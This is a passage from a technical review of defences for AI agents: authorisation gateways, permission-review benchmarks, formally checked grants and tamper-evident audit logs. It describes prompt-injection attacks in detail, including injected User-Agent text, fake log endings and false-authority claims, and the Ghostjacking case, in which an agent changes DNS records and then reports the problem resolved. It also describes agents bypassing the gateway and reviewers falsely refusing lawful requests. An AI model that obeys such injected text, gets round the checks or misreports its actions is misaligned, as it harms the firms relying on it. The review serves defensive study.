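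A comparison on nine of the case studies is more informative because it isolates the effect of checking the user's identity. The full gateway blocked all nine attacks, while a version with rules for arguments but no identity check blocked four. In the other five, the attacker impersonated someone and used a tool that the owner legitimately needs, such as the shell. Without knowing who the caller is, the gateway has to permit that tool for everyone or for nobody. Kodathala programmed both versions, so the comparison measures the contribution of the identity check but not how the gateway compares with a rival product.

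The third test used AgentDojo's banking tasks, with 20 pairs of user task and attacker goal for each of two models. The gateway's main rule in this test was a list of known payees. It blocked all seven calls the models made toward the attacker's goals, including payments and two password changes. It also blocked one legitimate payment because the payee was new. Blocking that payment lowered the share of clean tasks completed from 100% to 80% on both models, which implies there were only about five clean tasks.

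Neither model completed an attacker's goal even without a defence, so the gateway couldn't lower the attack success rate. The signatures contributed nothing either, because in these tasks the injected text acts through the real user's session, so the caller is genuine. Any policy engine with the same list of payees would have blocked the same calls.

The gateway's main limit is that an injection acting under the user's own authority passes if the rules allow the call. This is the confused deputy problem again, and better proof of identity doesn't solve it. The redirected payment of €1,840 to account 7731 would carry the clerk's valid signature, and only a list of approved payees would stop it.

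The agent must also have no way around the gateway. In tests with two agent programs, the model used the program's built-in shell, file and web tools when they were left on, and never went through the gateway. Kodathala suggests checking the configuration for such tools, putting the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway, and keeping all credentials on the gateway. The last measure is the strongest because an agent that bypasses the gateway then has no credentials to use.

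### Signed messages between agents

Firms that divide work among several agents have a further authentication problem, because one agent's output becomes another's instructions. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) built a six-agent system that analyses financial documents. They attacked it in 14 ways, with 50 texts each, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest of the three models' success rates. All three models are now old.

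When every message between agents carried a signature and a record of its origin, attacks on those messages fell from 31% to 2.8%. Attacks through tool outputs stayed at 43%, because signing internal messages doesn't protect against poisoned documents.

Even the first figure needs some caution, because a signature proves which agent sent a message but not that the agent was acting as its owner intended. In the experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, one agent passed a planted instruction to another in an ordinary request, and a signature on that request would have been valid. The steep fall that Paul and Nandy report therefore suggests that many of their test messages had no valid signature, as if an outsider had inserted them.

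Infrastructure outside the agents also limited each agent's tools to its role, so that the agent retrieving documents couldn't run code, for example. This stopped every observed attempt to use a forbidden tool, but indirect injection still succeeded in 34% of cases, since an attacker can do plenty of harm with the tools an agent is allowed to use.

The paper reports that the overall attack success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2% when a sanitiser and a detector of unusual message patterns were also used, although its rates for the four groups of attack average about 3.2%. The attack texts had been refined against the agents' prompts but not against these defences, so an adaptive attacker would probably succeed more often.

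### The same operation with different permission

aiAuthZ can look up a role because somebody has entered it in a table. If the permission is in a handover note, someone or something has to read the note. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested how well language models do this with a benchmark called AuthorizationPairs.

Each of its 50 scenarios fixes one complete operation, including the amount and the recipient, and varies only the evidence of permission. For example, a refund of $75 to a customer's original card is lawful if the employee has an active delegation for refunds of up to $100, and forbidden if a manager has withdrawn the delegation. Every scenario has two lawful and two forbidden versions, so a reviewer gets exactly half of them right if it always approves, always refuses, or judges by the operation alone.

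Three people with security experience labelled the 200 cases independently and agreed on 186 before they discussed the rest. The test used 40 scenarios (160 cases). If the reviewer allowed an operation, the test system carried it out in a simulated environment and checked the result. If the reviewer gave any other output, the system did not carry out the operation.

| Reviewer | Forbidden operations carried out (of 80) | Lawful operations carried out (of 80) | No usable decision (of 160) |
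|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, without reasoning | 6 | 65 | 0 |
| NeMo self-check | 14 | 72 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 17 | 69 | 0 |
| PolicyGuard | 47 | 46 | 67 |
| Nemotron | 58 | 76 | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard | 72 | 80 | 0 |

Two of the eight configurations classified all 160 cases correctly, which is encouraging for models of moderate size. Qwen3Guard did worst on forbidden operations because it screens for harmful content, and a refund isn't harmful content regardless of who orders it. Jing and colleagues included it as a control and didn't expect it to assess permissions. Kodathala saw the same weakness when a content classifier flagged only four of the eight attacks on tools. Companies shouldn't count a content-safety filter as an authorisation check.

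The perfect scores didn't last on a harder set of 1,215 requests, taken from public examples for two policy engines, OpenFGA and Cedar. Qwen3.5-27B made 11 errors, ten of them false refusals. Its one wrong approval let a user view a folder because he owned a document inside it. Safeguard wrongly refused 174 of 767 lawful requests, including an employee's request to see an expense claim she had submitted. Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 of 448 forbidden requests.

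The correct answers on this set came from policy engines. A firm whose rules are already written for such an engine has no reason to use a language model to apply them, since the engine does so without these errors. A model is useful when the evidence exists only in prose, and even then it could extract the facts and leave the decision to an engine, though Jing and colleagues didn't test that arrangement. Their cases measure how well a reviewer reads genuine evidence. Handling a forged handover note is a different problem, closer to the one that signatures address.

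### Blocked operations that nobody refused

When a system fails closed, a broken reviewer can look strict, because every unusable answer blocks an operation.

Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B for a structured review listing the policy's requirements, the model's findings, the evidence and the decision. In each of three runs, 117 to 124 of the 160 answers were unusable because their format was wrong. Qwen3.5-27B, with its reasoning switched off, produced 48 to 50 unusable answers.

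An earlier run with the smaller model shows that the totals can be misleading. None of the 80 forbidden operations went through, but the model refused only 22 of them. The other 58 stopped because its output was malformed. Only 10 of the 80 lawful operations went through.

The team fixed this by forcing the output to follow the required format as the model generated it, which made every answer usable. In the repeated runs, the smaller model let through 68 or 69 of the 80 lawful operations and between zero and six forbidden ones. The larger model let through 74 or 75 lawful operations and no forbidden ones.

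The repair also changed which lawful requests succeeded. The team compared the repaired version with a plain one that asks only for a decision. In the earlier run, 13 more lawful requests succeeded with the repaired version, but two that had worked with the plain one failed. One was the $75 refund under a valid delegation, and the other was an update to a patient's care plan after a proper handover. The overall gain does not help an employee whose routine refund stops working. Jing and colleagues recommend choosing a list of lawful requests that must keep working and testing each one after every change to a guardrail.

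An audit log should therefore record whether an action was blocked by a refusal or by a failed review. Otherwise, an investigator may mistake a formatting error for attempted fraud.

### When a second reviewer makes things worse

Asking a second model to confirm every approval seems likely to make a check safer. Jing and colleagues calculated the effect from the recorded answers to the 1,215 requests, assuming that an operation runs only if every reviewer allows it.

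| Reviewers | Wrong approvals (of 448) | Lawful approvals (of 767) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B alone | 261 | 656 |
| Qwen3.5-27B alone | 1 | 757 |
| Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 648 |
| Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard | 0 | 586 |

Adding the strong model is well worthwhile for a firm that already uses the weak one, because it removes 260 wrong approvals and loses only eight lawful ones. Adding the weak model to the strong one removes no wrong approvals and loses 109 lawful ones. Adding Safeguard to the strong model removes its single wrong approval but blocks 171 lawful requests, 166 by refusing them and five by failing to give a usable answer.

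On this set, Safeguard is worth adding only if a wrong approval does more than 171 times as much harm as a false refusal. That may be true of large payments. But about 37% of the test requests were forbidden, far more than a firm would normally see. If 1% of requests were forbidden and the error rates stayed the same, the ratio would have to exceed roughly 9,900. The exact number means little because it depends on one wrong approval, but an extra reviewer is much harder to justify when nearly all requests are legitimate.

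### Exact grants and their price

*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, November 2026) leaves the decision to software, with grants meant to be precise enough to stop an injection that uses the user's own authority. Like *Tether*, it uses rules written in Lean 4, and its developers proved that the program applies these rules as formally defined.

Before each tool call, LeanGuard takes the relevant facts from the application's database and a record of earlier events. Text that a tool returns never counts as evidence, so an email can't establish that the customer has agreed to something. LeanGuard allows the call only if at least one rule permits it, every requirement is met, no prohibition applies and every check ran without an error.

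In the version for business applications, a grant specifies the person, the organisation, the record, the operation, the destination, the maximum amount and the period of validity. The call must match the grant exactly. Sensitive actions also need a confirmation that is less than ten minutes old, covers the call's exact arguments and works only once. If the clerk had confirmed a payment to Northfield's usual account, that confirmation couldn't authorise a payment to account 7731.

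Sankar and colleagues tested this with five Qwen models on DTap, a collection of attacks and ordinary tasks in simulated applications. In their read-only deployment, the agent had permission to read the customer's records and public data but not to change anything, and nobody was there to confirm an action.

| | Without LeanGuard | With LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
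| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Benign tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| Telecom only: direct attacks that succeeded | 55.1% | 2.4% |
| Telecom only: benign tasks completed | 75.1% | 75.3% |

The agent completed fewer tasks because the set-up prevented it from writing anything, so it couldn't book a trip or place a trade. In travel, finance and law it completed no benign tasks. In the medical application, LeanGuard denied even patient registration, so almost everything after that failed. Telecom was the exception because its ordinary tasks rarely require changes.

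The same set-up also inflates the security figures. An attack that needs a payment will fail if the agent can't make payments, however well the rest of the check works. The telecom results show that a read-only agent can be both safe and useful when its job is to look things up. For an assistant that pays invoices, the important experiment would be to repeat the attacks with realistic write permissions. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that their read-only figures overstate the protection such a deployment would have.

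Another test of LeanGuard, without attackers, gave agents permission to make changes in 278 customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ²-bench. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without LeanGuard and 70.9% with it when they received an explanation of each denial, a difference that could be due to chance. They completed 68.9% when denials came without an explanation. So exact rules needn't ruin an agent's usefulness, at least when somebody is available to confirm its actions. In this test, another language model filled that role by simulating a confirmation screen, and it sometimes recorded confirmations incorrectly.

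The DTap percentages also exclude episodes that ended without a score, which were about 10% of episodes without LeanGuard and 14% of episodes with it. Many of these had exceeded the model's context limit or caused the benchmark's judge to fail. Excluding them could shift the attack rates somewhat in either direction, but hardly enough to explain the fall from 57.9% to 5.9%.

LeanGuard checks only tool calls, so it can't stop an attack that does its damage in the agent's answer. The agent needs no grant to write a misleading answer, and a reader with full authority may then act on it. In customer service and travel, such attacks succeeded in 30.2% of episodes with LeanGuard, compared with 41.0% without it. In the medical tasks, five types of attack still had success rates between 21.4% and 37.0%, including direct attacks that aimed at a false diagnosis or at making the agent ignore a patient's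 allergies.

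## Experiments on audit logs built for forensics

After the finance manager discovers that the €18,400 payment request was fraudulent, an investigator opens the invoice assistant's log to find out what else happened that day. The investigator needs to know what text reached the agent and where it came from, what the agent proposed, which rule blocked it and why, who approved it, and what ran. The log is of little use if it lacks these details or if the attacker could have changed it unnoticed.

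### A complete record of one refusal

The log in the invoice example had only five columns. The fuller record below, also invented, covers the payment that was blocked at 10:02. The clerk had asked only for a summary.

| Question | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| When did this happen, and what wrote the record? | Time; recorder | 10:02:07; the gateway in front of the payment tool |
| Who was asking, and for what? | User; request | Accounts clerk; "Summarise today's supplier emails" |
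| What arrived, and from where? | Sources read | 12 emails, each with its message ID, sender, arrival time and hash |
| What did the agent propose? | Proposed call | Pay €1,840 to account 7731 |
| Which rule refused it? | Check; rule; version of the rules | Task scope; "summaries use reading tools only"; version 12 |
| Did the check work? | Check status | Completed |
| What was the decision, and why? | Verdict; reason code | Block; OUT_OF_TASK_SCOPE |
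| Who approved it? | Approval | None requested |
| What ran, and what changed? | Execution; effect | Nothing; no change |
| Is the log intact? | Hash of the previous record | 4f1a |

A hash is a short, fixed-length code that a function such as SHA-256 computes from any data. Changing a single character produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct other data with the same code. The record therefore doesn't need to contain the emails. The firm can store them separately and use the hashes to check later that they are unchanged. This protects privacy and keeps the attacker's text out of a log that a language model may later read.

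The check status is separate from the verdict so that an unusable review, like those in AuthorizationPairs, doesn't look like a refusal. If the scope check had crashed, the verdict would still be "block", but the status would be "no usable answer" and the reason code would be CHECK_FAILED.

The source of the text is the hardest field to fill. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, recommend logging the identifier or web address of each retrieved document, its author, how recently it changed, and a hash of the passage the model received. They also recommend logging the passage's position in the prompt, because a model is more likely to follow instructions near the end. Their position paper doesn't test whether these fields help investigators.

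Even a full list of sources doesn't show which one misled the model. In this case the investigator can search the 12 emails for "7731" and find the note about the new bank. An injection that told the agent to delete a file with an ordinary name would be harder to trace.

### What two designs record

ClawGuard, which writes rules for each task before the agent reads anything, logs four things for each action: the proposed call, the result of evaluating it against the rules, the verdict and the time. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built Agent Flight Recorder, a prototype of about 1,500 lines of Python that logs eight fields for each action.

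| Question | ClawGuard | Agent Flight Recorder |
|---|---|---|
| What arrived, and from where? | Not recorded | *Context provenance*: the sources and tool outputs used, with hashes of the sources, and whether the system was a live or a test one |
| What did the agent propose? | The call, with secrets removed | *Intent*: the tool's name and arguments |
| Which rule refused it? | Only the combined result of all the rules | *Policy evaluation*: the guardrails that checked the action, their verdicts and the version of the rules |
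| Who approved it? | Not recorded | *Human approval*: the approver, the text they saw and the time |
| What ran, and what changed? | Only "allow" or "block" | *Execution*: the exact command; *effects*: the result, change or error |
| Which software was running? | Not recorded | *Code provenance*: hashes of the agent, its tools and its skills |
| Which agent passed on the task? | Not recorded | *Delegation provenance*: the requesting agent and the authority it granted |

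In ClawGuard's blog example, a planted command led the agent to try to send out the user's private key. The log entry contains the shell command, the result "deny", the verdict "block" and the time. An investigator can see where the key would have gone, but not which blog post contained the command. The entry also doesn't identify either of the two rules that forbade the call.

Zhao and colleagues use "block" for calls that a rule forbids, calls that the user rejects and calls that the user doesn't answer in time. The evaluation result distinguishes the first group, because calls that go to the user have the result "ambiguous", but rejections and timeouts look identical. A user who rejected a payment may have recognised the attack, whereas a timeout may only mean that the user was away.

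ClawGuard's published procedure also logs an allowed call after the tool has run. If the computer crashes between those two steps, the action has happened but the log has no record of it.

Agent Flight Recorder covers far more but also has gaps. None of its eight fields holds the user's original request, so the record of a blocked payment wouldn't show that the clerk had wanted a summary. The possible verdicts are allow, deny and escalate, so there is no way to mark a check that malfunctioned. The design also deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that reasoning varies between models and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and that model providers may forbid customers to log it.

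### Deleting a record from a hash chain

A complete record is of little use if the attacker can edit it afterwards. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) reports that investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcripts.

The usual protection is a hash chain, in which each record contains the hash of the previous one. The table shows the three records from the invoice example, with invented four-character hashes in place of real SHA-256 hashes, which have 64 characters.

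| Record | Event | Hash of previous record | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14, email cleaned | None | 4f1a |
| 2 | 10:02, payment of €1,840 blocked | 4f1a | 9c27 |
| 3 | 11:40, payment of €18,400 escalated | 9c27 | e05b |

If an attacker deletes record 2, record 3 still contains that record's hash, 9c27, but the record now before it has the hash 4f1a. Anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch. Editing record 2 also causes a mismatch, because it changes the record's hash.

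Deleting record 3 leaves no such trace, because records 1 and 2 still form a valid chain and contain no sign that a third record existed. An attacker with full control of the log can also delete record 2 and change record 3 to contain 4f1a. In a longer log, the attacker would have to recompute every later record too, but a program can do this quickly because hashing requires no secret key.

Keeping the latest hash somewhere the attacker can't reach, known as anchoring, solves both problems. If the firm sent e05b to its auditor at 11:41, any later version of the log must contain a record with that hash, and neither the shortened chain nor the rewritten one does. The aiAuthZ gateway uses a chain of this kind, and Kodathala suggests anchoring the latest hash in a public log or in storage that nobody can overwrite. The gateway can't do this by itself, so the protection depends on the operator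 setting it up.

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, used hash chains to protect the log entries that a computer wrote before an attacker took it over. The protection does not extend to later entries, and Bindschaedler and colleagues accept the same limit. An attacker who controls the machine that writes the log can write false entries, and a hash chain will preserve them just as it preserves true ones.

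### Merkle trees and anchoring

To check one record in a simple chain, an outsider needs the other records as well. This is awkward if the firm wants to prove a single refusal to its bank without disclosing thousands of other events. A Merkle tree solves this by combining hashes in pairs. With four records whose hashes are A, B, C and D, the calculation is as follows, where H is the hash function and + joins two hashes:

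```
AB   = H(A + B)
CD   = H(C + D)
root = H(AB + CD)
```

Suppose the bank already has the root and the firm wants to prove that the third record belongs to the log. The firm sends the bank that record and the hashes D and AB. The bank computes C from the record, then CD, then the root, and compares the result with its own copy. It never sees the other three records. The number of extra hashes grows slowly, from two for four records to seven for 100 and 20 for a million.

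Agent Flight Recorder builds one tree for each batch of events, with 100 events per batch in most of the tests. It then links the batches:

R(t) = H(M(t) + R(t−1))

M(t) is the root of the tree for batch *t*, and R(t) is the value the system anchors. Each R depends on the one before it, so removing a whole batch leaves a gap that a verifier can detect.

Bindschaedler and colleagues record these values on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. Each entry holds only the 32-byte value and a link to the previous entry, not the log's content. They list three alternatives: a digest signed by the operator, a timestamping service, and a transparency log (a public list that only allows additions). All three require the parties to agree beforehand on whose key or service to trust.

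This advantage of a blockchain probably matters little for most firms. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits. A neutral anchor becomes useful when two organisations dispute what an agent did and neither trusts the other's records. It also exposes a forked log, in which an operator shows one version to the bank and another to the auditor. Both versions are valid chains, but only one matches the anchored values.

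Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $6,885 on Ethereum's main network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. These estimates combine the computing work measured on a test network with assumed fees. At one event per second, each batch covers 100 seconds. Batches of ten would shorten that to ten seconds but raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95.

An anchor proves that a record existed by a certain time and hasn't changed since. Brömme, whose paper proposes a similar design but doesn't test it, warns that a compromised logger could suppress the real event and anchor a harmless substitute, which would pass every later check.

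### How Agent Flight Recorder performed

The main tests used streams of up to 10,000 events, generated by a program that imitates an agent's tool calls. Bindschaedler and colleagues added one layer at a time to see what each contributed.

| Version | Median time per event | Storage per event | Edits and deletions detected | Forks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 µs | 272 bytes | 0% | 0% |
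| With structured fields | 6.0 µs | 476 bytes | 0% | 0% |
| With a hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 bytes | 90% | 0% |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 512 bytes | 100% | 0% |
| With anchoring | 47.6 µs | 512 bytes | 100% | 100% |

The full system takes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes to record an event. The paper describes these totals as the added overhead, but the increase over the plain log is about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Both delays are negligible beside a tool call that contacts a server or a model response that takes several seconds. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds, because every hundredth event closes a batch and the system signs the new anchor. A production system could sign the anchor in the background.

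A replay of five real programming runs showed the same pattern, with logging taking about 14 microseconds longer than with the plain log. The replay contained only 38 events, none of them an approval or a handover between agents.

The tampering tests applied each kind of attack at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The hash chain alone missed the edit and the deletion of the final record, for the reason given above, but detected every reordering. The full system detected all 40 attempts and raised no false alarms. This result serves more as a check that the program works than as a statistical estimate, because a changed record almost always produces a different hash.

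The tests also left out the most vulnerable records, those in an unfinished batch, because the 10,000 events divided evenly into batches of 100. An attacker who took over the machine seconds after a refusal could delete the record before the system closed and anchored its batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that detecting whether the end of a log was cut off after a takeover requires a copy on another machine. Brömme suggests anchoring important events immediately and leaving routine ones for the next batch. Immediate anchoring seems sensible for refusals because a firm should have few of them.

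The third experiment planted failures in the logs and measured how well searches found them. In the prompt injection scenario, the five searches were for the poisoned document, the tool calls that followed it, the guardrail's evaluation, any handover to another agent, and the whole chain of events. A text search of the plain log for words such as "guardrail" returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, a precision of 0.013. The text search for the handover returned 13 matches with one correct, a precision of 0.077. Searches by field had a precision of 1.0 on all five questions and missed nothing.

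All of that improvement came from the structured fields, not from the hash chain, the trees or the blockchain. A firm whose main problem is slow investigations can therefore get most of the benefit by logging named fields. The size of the improvement is harder to judge, because Bindschaedler and colleagues planted the failures and wrote the searches themselves, and they compared their system with a plain log instead of an established auditing product. An investigator with 79 matches could also read them all in an hour or refine the search, which would no longer be practical with millions of events.

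### Comparing the log with what happened

None of these techniques can reveal an action that never reached the log. If the agent pays through a tool that bypasses the recorder, the chain stays valid but omits the payment. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their design goals. They suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove which program it is executing, so an outsider could check that nobody had altered the gateway, but they haven't built this.

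Another approach is to compare the log with an independent list of what actually changed, much as an accountant compares the books with a bank statement. Metere (2026), in *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, describes such a check. It counts the real changes by type and target, does the same for the log entries that report a successful action, and looks for differences. With the invoice assistant, it could find these:

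- The bank made a payment that has no entry in the log, so the agent bypassed the gate.
- The log contains a payment that the bank never made, so the entry is forged.
- The log reports that a payment failed, but some of the money left the account anyway.
- The log names Northfield's usual account, but the money went to 7731.

Metere tested whether the check could detect forgery by adding log entries for actions that never happened. The check flagged all 200 forged entries and none of the 200 honest ones. But the test program wrote each forged entry without the matching change, so any working comparison would have found them all. The software also came from Metere's own consulting firm, and he compared it with the original version of OpenClaw, which has no such log.

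The paper also reports perfect detection for the other three problems, but those tests ran chat messages containing suspicious phrases, secrets or personal data through pattern filters instead of using the comparison. The paper therefore doesn't test the most useful part of the idea, which is finding real actions that are missing from the log.

The comparison ignores the content, order and timing of actions. If the log recorded a payment of €1,840 to account 7731 but the bank had sent €18,400, the type and target would still match, so the check would pass. Metere also excludes collusion by a privileged operator and theft that only reads data, because such theft changes nothing.

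Refusals are especially hard to check with this method because a successful block leaves no outside record to compare with the log. The comparison can reveal a failed block, where the log records a block but the bank shows the payment. But if an attacker deletes the record of a successful block, or a firm invents one to look careful, there is no mismatch. The hash chain and its anchor are the main protection for these records.

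### Erasing data without breaking the chain

Logs of an agent's work contain personal data, and a firm may want or need to delete some of it. Deleting a whole record would break the chain, just as an attacker's deletion would.

Kodathala's aiAuthZ avoids this by keeping the content out of the chain. Each row stores the encrypted message or the tool's encrypted arguments and results, but the row's hash covers only hashes of that content, the decision and similar details. When the retention period ends, the gateway clears the encrypted content, marks the row as redacted and adds a record of the redaction. The chain still passes verification, and the log still proves that the gateway refused a certain call at a certain time.

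If the content the firm erased was short or predictable, somebody with the log could recover it by hashing likely candidates until one matched the remaining hash. Erasure also destroys the investigator's best evidence, because nobody can then read the arguments of the blocked payment. A firm therefore has to keep the content for at least as long as it usually takes to discover an attack.

Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each event with its own key, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand can receive just those three keys. The system derives these keys from a batch key. Destroying one event's key doesn't erase the event, because anyone with the batch key can derive the event's key again. To erase the event, the firm has to destroy or replace the batch key, which also affects the other events in the batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this satisfies data-protection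 law.

Kodathala's gateway also issues a receipt for each message it accepts, a QR code that people can keep outside the log. When the images were handled in eight ways, including compression, cropping and screenshots, 94% of the receipts still passed verification. None of 25 forgeries made with the wrong key passed. A receipt proves which user sent which message. It would show that the clerk asked for Northfield's invoice to be paid, but not that the clerk chose account 7731. The gateway also holds the key that produces the receipts, so an outsider who distrusts the operator has no reason to accept one as proof.

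### A draft standard for agent logs

Every system above uses its own format, which makes it hard to follow an attack from one firm's agent to another's. In *Agent Audit Trail*, Sharif (2026) proposes a common format to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards. Each record has 12 mandatory fields, including the time, the agent, the type of action, its outcome and the hash of the previous record.

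The outcome field separates "denied" from "failure" and "timeout", so an investigator can tell a refused action from one that broke down. A denied record can also contain optional reason codes. Most of the nine suggested codes concern identity, permission or repeated messages, such as CAPABILITY_NOT_GRANTED and REPLAY_DETECTED. None covers failed sanitation, an action outside the user's task or a check that broke. Firms can add their own codes, but another firm's software may not recognise them.

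The second version, from August 2026, requires the system to record a decision to deny an action before the action could run, because a refusal recorded afterwards wouldn't prove that anything had stopped the action. The recorder must therefore label each record as written before, during or after the event. A dishonest recorder could set this label falsely, so the draft also allows a timestamp from an outside service. If the recorder isn't the agent, the record must identify the recorder.

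The format stores hashes in place of personal data. In the first version of the Sharif draft, from March 2026, the record of a tool call contains the tool's name but only a hash of its arguments. An investigator with only this record would learn that the agent had tried to make a payment, but not that the payee was account 7731. The firm must keep the original arguments somewhere else and be able to find them.

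The draft is still far from being a standard. One person submitted it, and the IETF's page for the first version listed no responsible director and no part of the organisation that had adopted it. The second version expires on 19 February 2027 unless a new one replaces it. Bindschaedler and colleagues criticise the first version for lacking an evaluation, Merkle trees and a way to disclose single events.

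Two other drafts compete with it. One, on the IETF site, proposes linking the user's intent, the delegation, the authorisation and the execution across several systems. In the other, AGTP-LOG, also on the IETF (2026) site, the platform that operates the log signs every entry. An agent doesn't have the key, so it can't forge its own history. The platform's operator could still forge entries, so a bank in a dispute with that operator would also want an outside anchor.

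## Experiments in which a logged attack hijacks the agent that reads the log

An investigator with thousands of log entries to read may ask a language model to summarise them. But a guardrail's log can contain the very text that an attacker wrote to mislead a model. The attack then takes four steps:

1. An attacker sends a web request or an email that contains an instruction to an AI assistant.
2. A filter or firewall blocks it and copies its text word for word into the log.
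3. Later, an employee asks an AI assistant to review the blocked requests, and the assistant reads the entry.
4. The assistant takes the text for an instruction and carries it out, or reports that nothing is wrong.

This is indirect prompt injection with a log in place of the email. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that delivery takes no effort from the attacker. Companies routinely record hostile traffic, whereas someone who plants an instruction on a web page has to wait for the victim's agent to visit it. The assistant that reads the log may also have more power than the agent behind the filter. The invoice assistant can only pay suppliers, but an assistant that helps engineers investigate faults often has permission to fix them.

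### An early case at Google

The security firm Tenable found an early case in Gemini Cloud Assist, which explains log entries to Google Cloud customers. Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes how the firm's researchers sent a web request to a mock victim's service with an instruction in the User-Agent field, which normally gives the browser's name and version but can contain anything the sender writes. They also added the punctuation that ends the field in the log's format, so that Gemini would read the rest as something other than log data. When the mock victim asked Gemini to explain the entry, its summary included a phishing link. The interface showed the injected text only to users who clicked for more details.

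Google fixed the problem within three months of Tenable's report in December 2024. According to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), log summaries no longer contain clickable links. This makes phishing harder, but injected text can presumably still reach the model and make a summary false.

### Ghostjacking

On 9 August 2026, the Israeli startup Tenet Security demonstrated a more damaging attack, Ghostjacking, at the hacker conference DEF CON. One target was a company whose AI agent could both read the log of its Cloudflare firewall and change the company's Cloudflare settings.

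SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes the attack. The attacker sends a web request whose User-Agent field imitates a security scanner's finding, and Cloudflare's firewall blocks and logs the request. When an analyst asks the agent to review the event, the agent treats the finding as genuine and tries to fix the problem by changing the company's DNS records, the public entries that direct web visitors and email to the right servers. The attacker can then redirect both. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, the agent then reports the issue as resolved.

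The firewall correctly blocked the request. The agent had permission to change DNS records, so an authorisation check would have passed. A task-scope check could have refused the change if the analyst had asked only for a review, but it would have had much less basis for refusing if the analyst had asked the agent to fix whatever it found.

Tenet, which sells protection against such attacks, claims that the attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. If that figure comes from just ten attempts, the true rate could be from about 55% to nearly 100%.

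The number of companies at risk is also less certain than some reports suggest. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) opens by calling half of Fortune 500 companies vulnerable. That figure seems to come from the shares that use Cloudflare (42%) or Datadog, a monitoring service (48%). But a company is exposed only if it also has an agent that can read the logs and act on them. SC Media reports that Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare set-up, including six in the Fortune 500.

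Tenet also attacked agents that read error reports from Datadog and Sentry, a similar service. In these cases no defence had blocked anything. The attacker used a key that many websites expose in public code to submit a false error report with a false remedy, and the agent ran the attacker's program. Sentry's own AI, Seer, could read the report first and present the remedy as its own conclusion, which the coding agent then accepted.

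Tenet reported its findings to all three vendors in June. Sentry responded with a content filter (SC Media, *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, 2026). The filter looks for one specific string, according to Callahan's *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* (2026), so it stops only attackers who copy Tenet's wording. Callahan also reports that Sentry declined to make a deeper change, which it called "technically not defensible".

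Tenet says all three platforms acknowledge they can't close the gap at their end. For Cloudflare and Datadog, this is Tenet's account rather than a statement from either company. Anthropic fixed a flaw that Tenet found in Claude Desktop, but the attack exploiting it used a malicious document instead of a log.

### When the model can only write a report

Pandey and Bhujang tested GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model by current standards, without giving it any tools. They generated artificial logs of attacks such as SQL injection and added an instruction to a field that an attacker could control. The model had to label each log as harmless or malicious, summarise it, or recommend a response. The study combined these three tasks with four styles of injection and four levels of defence, giving 48 conditions with 120 malicious logs in each.

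Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions and orders with a prefix that made them look like encoded text rarely or never worked. The other two styles were much more effective. One claimed authority, for example by posing as the administrator of the security team. The other imitated the end of the log and added a final verdict of "benign". The table shows how often these two styles succeeded.

| Defence | False authority: label | False authority: summary | False authority: advice | Fake ending: label | Fake ending: summary | Fake ending: advice |
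|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 49% | 34% | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Tags around each field and a warning that the contents are untrusted | 15% | 44% | 11% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Tags, warning and a keyword filter | 22% | 35% | 21% | 22% | 27% | 8% |
| Tags, warning and a fixed set of answers | 33% | 24% | 20% | 16% | 38% | 10% |

Summaries were the most vulnerable, with the fake ending working in 96% of cases. In those cases, the model left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. It hardly ever called the log benign outright, so software that scans summaries for the word "benign" would miss nearly all of these failures.

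The paper reports that the average success rate fell from 26.6% without a defence to 11.8% with the best one. But half of the attacks in that average rarely succeeded even without a defence. For the two attack styles in the table, the average fell from 50.5% to 22.5% with the keyword filter and to 23.5% with fixed answers.

Forcing the model to choose from fixed answers sometimes increased errors. When attacks used false authority, the model mislabelled 33% of malicious logs, compared with 15% with the tags and warning alone. Fixed answers prevent the model from repeating the attacker's text, but the model can still choose the wrong answer.

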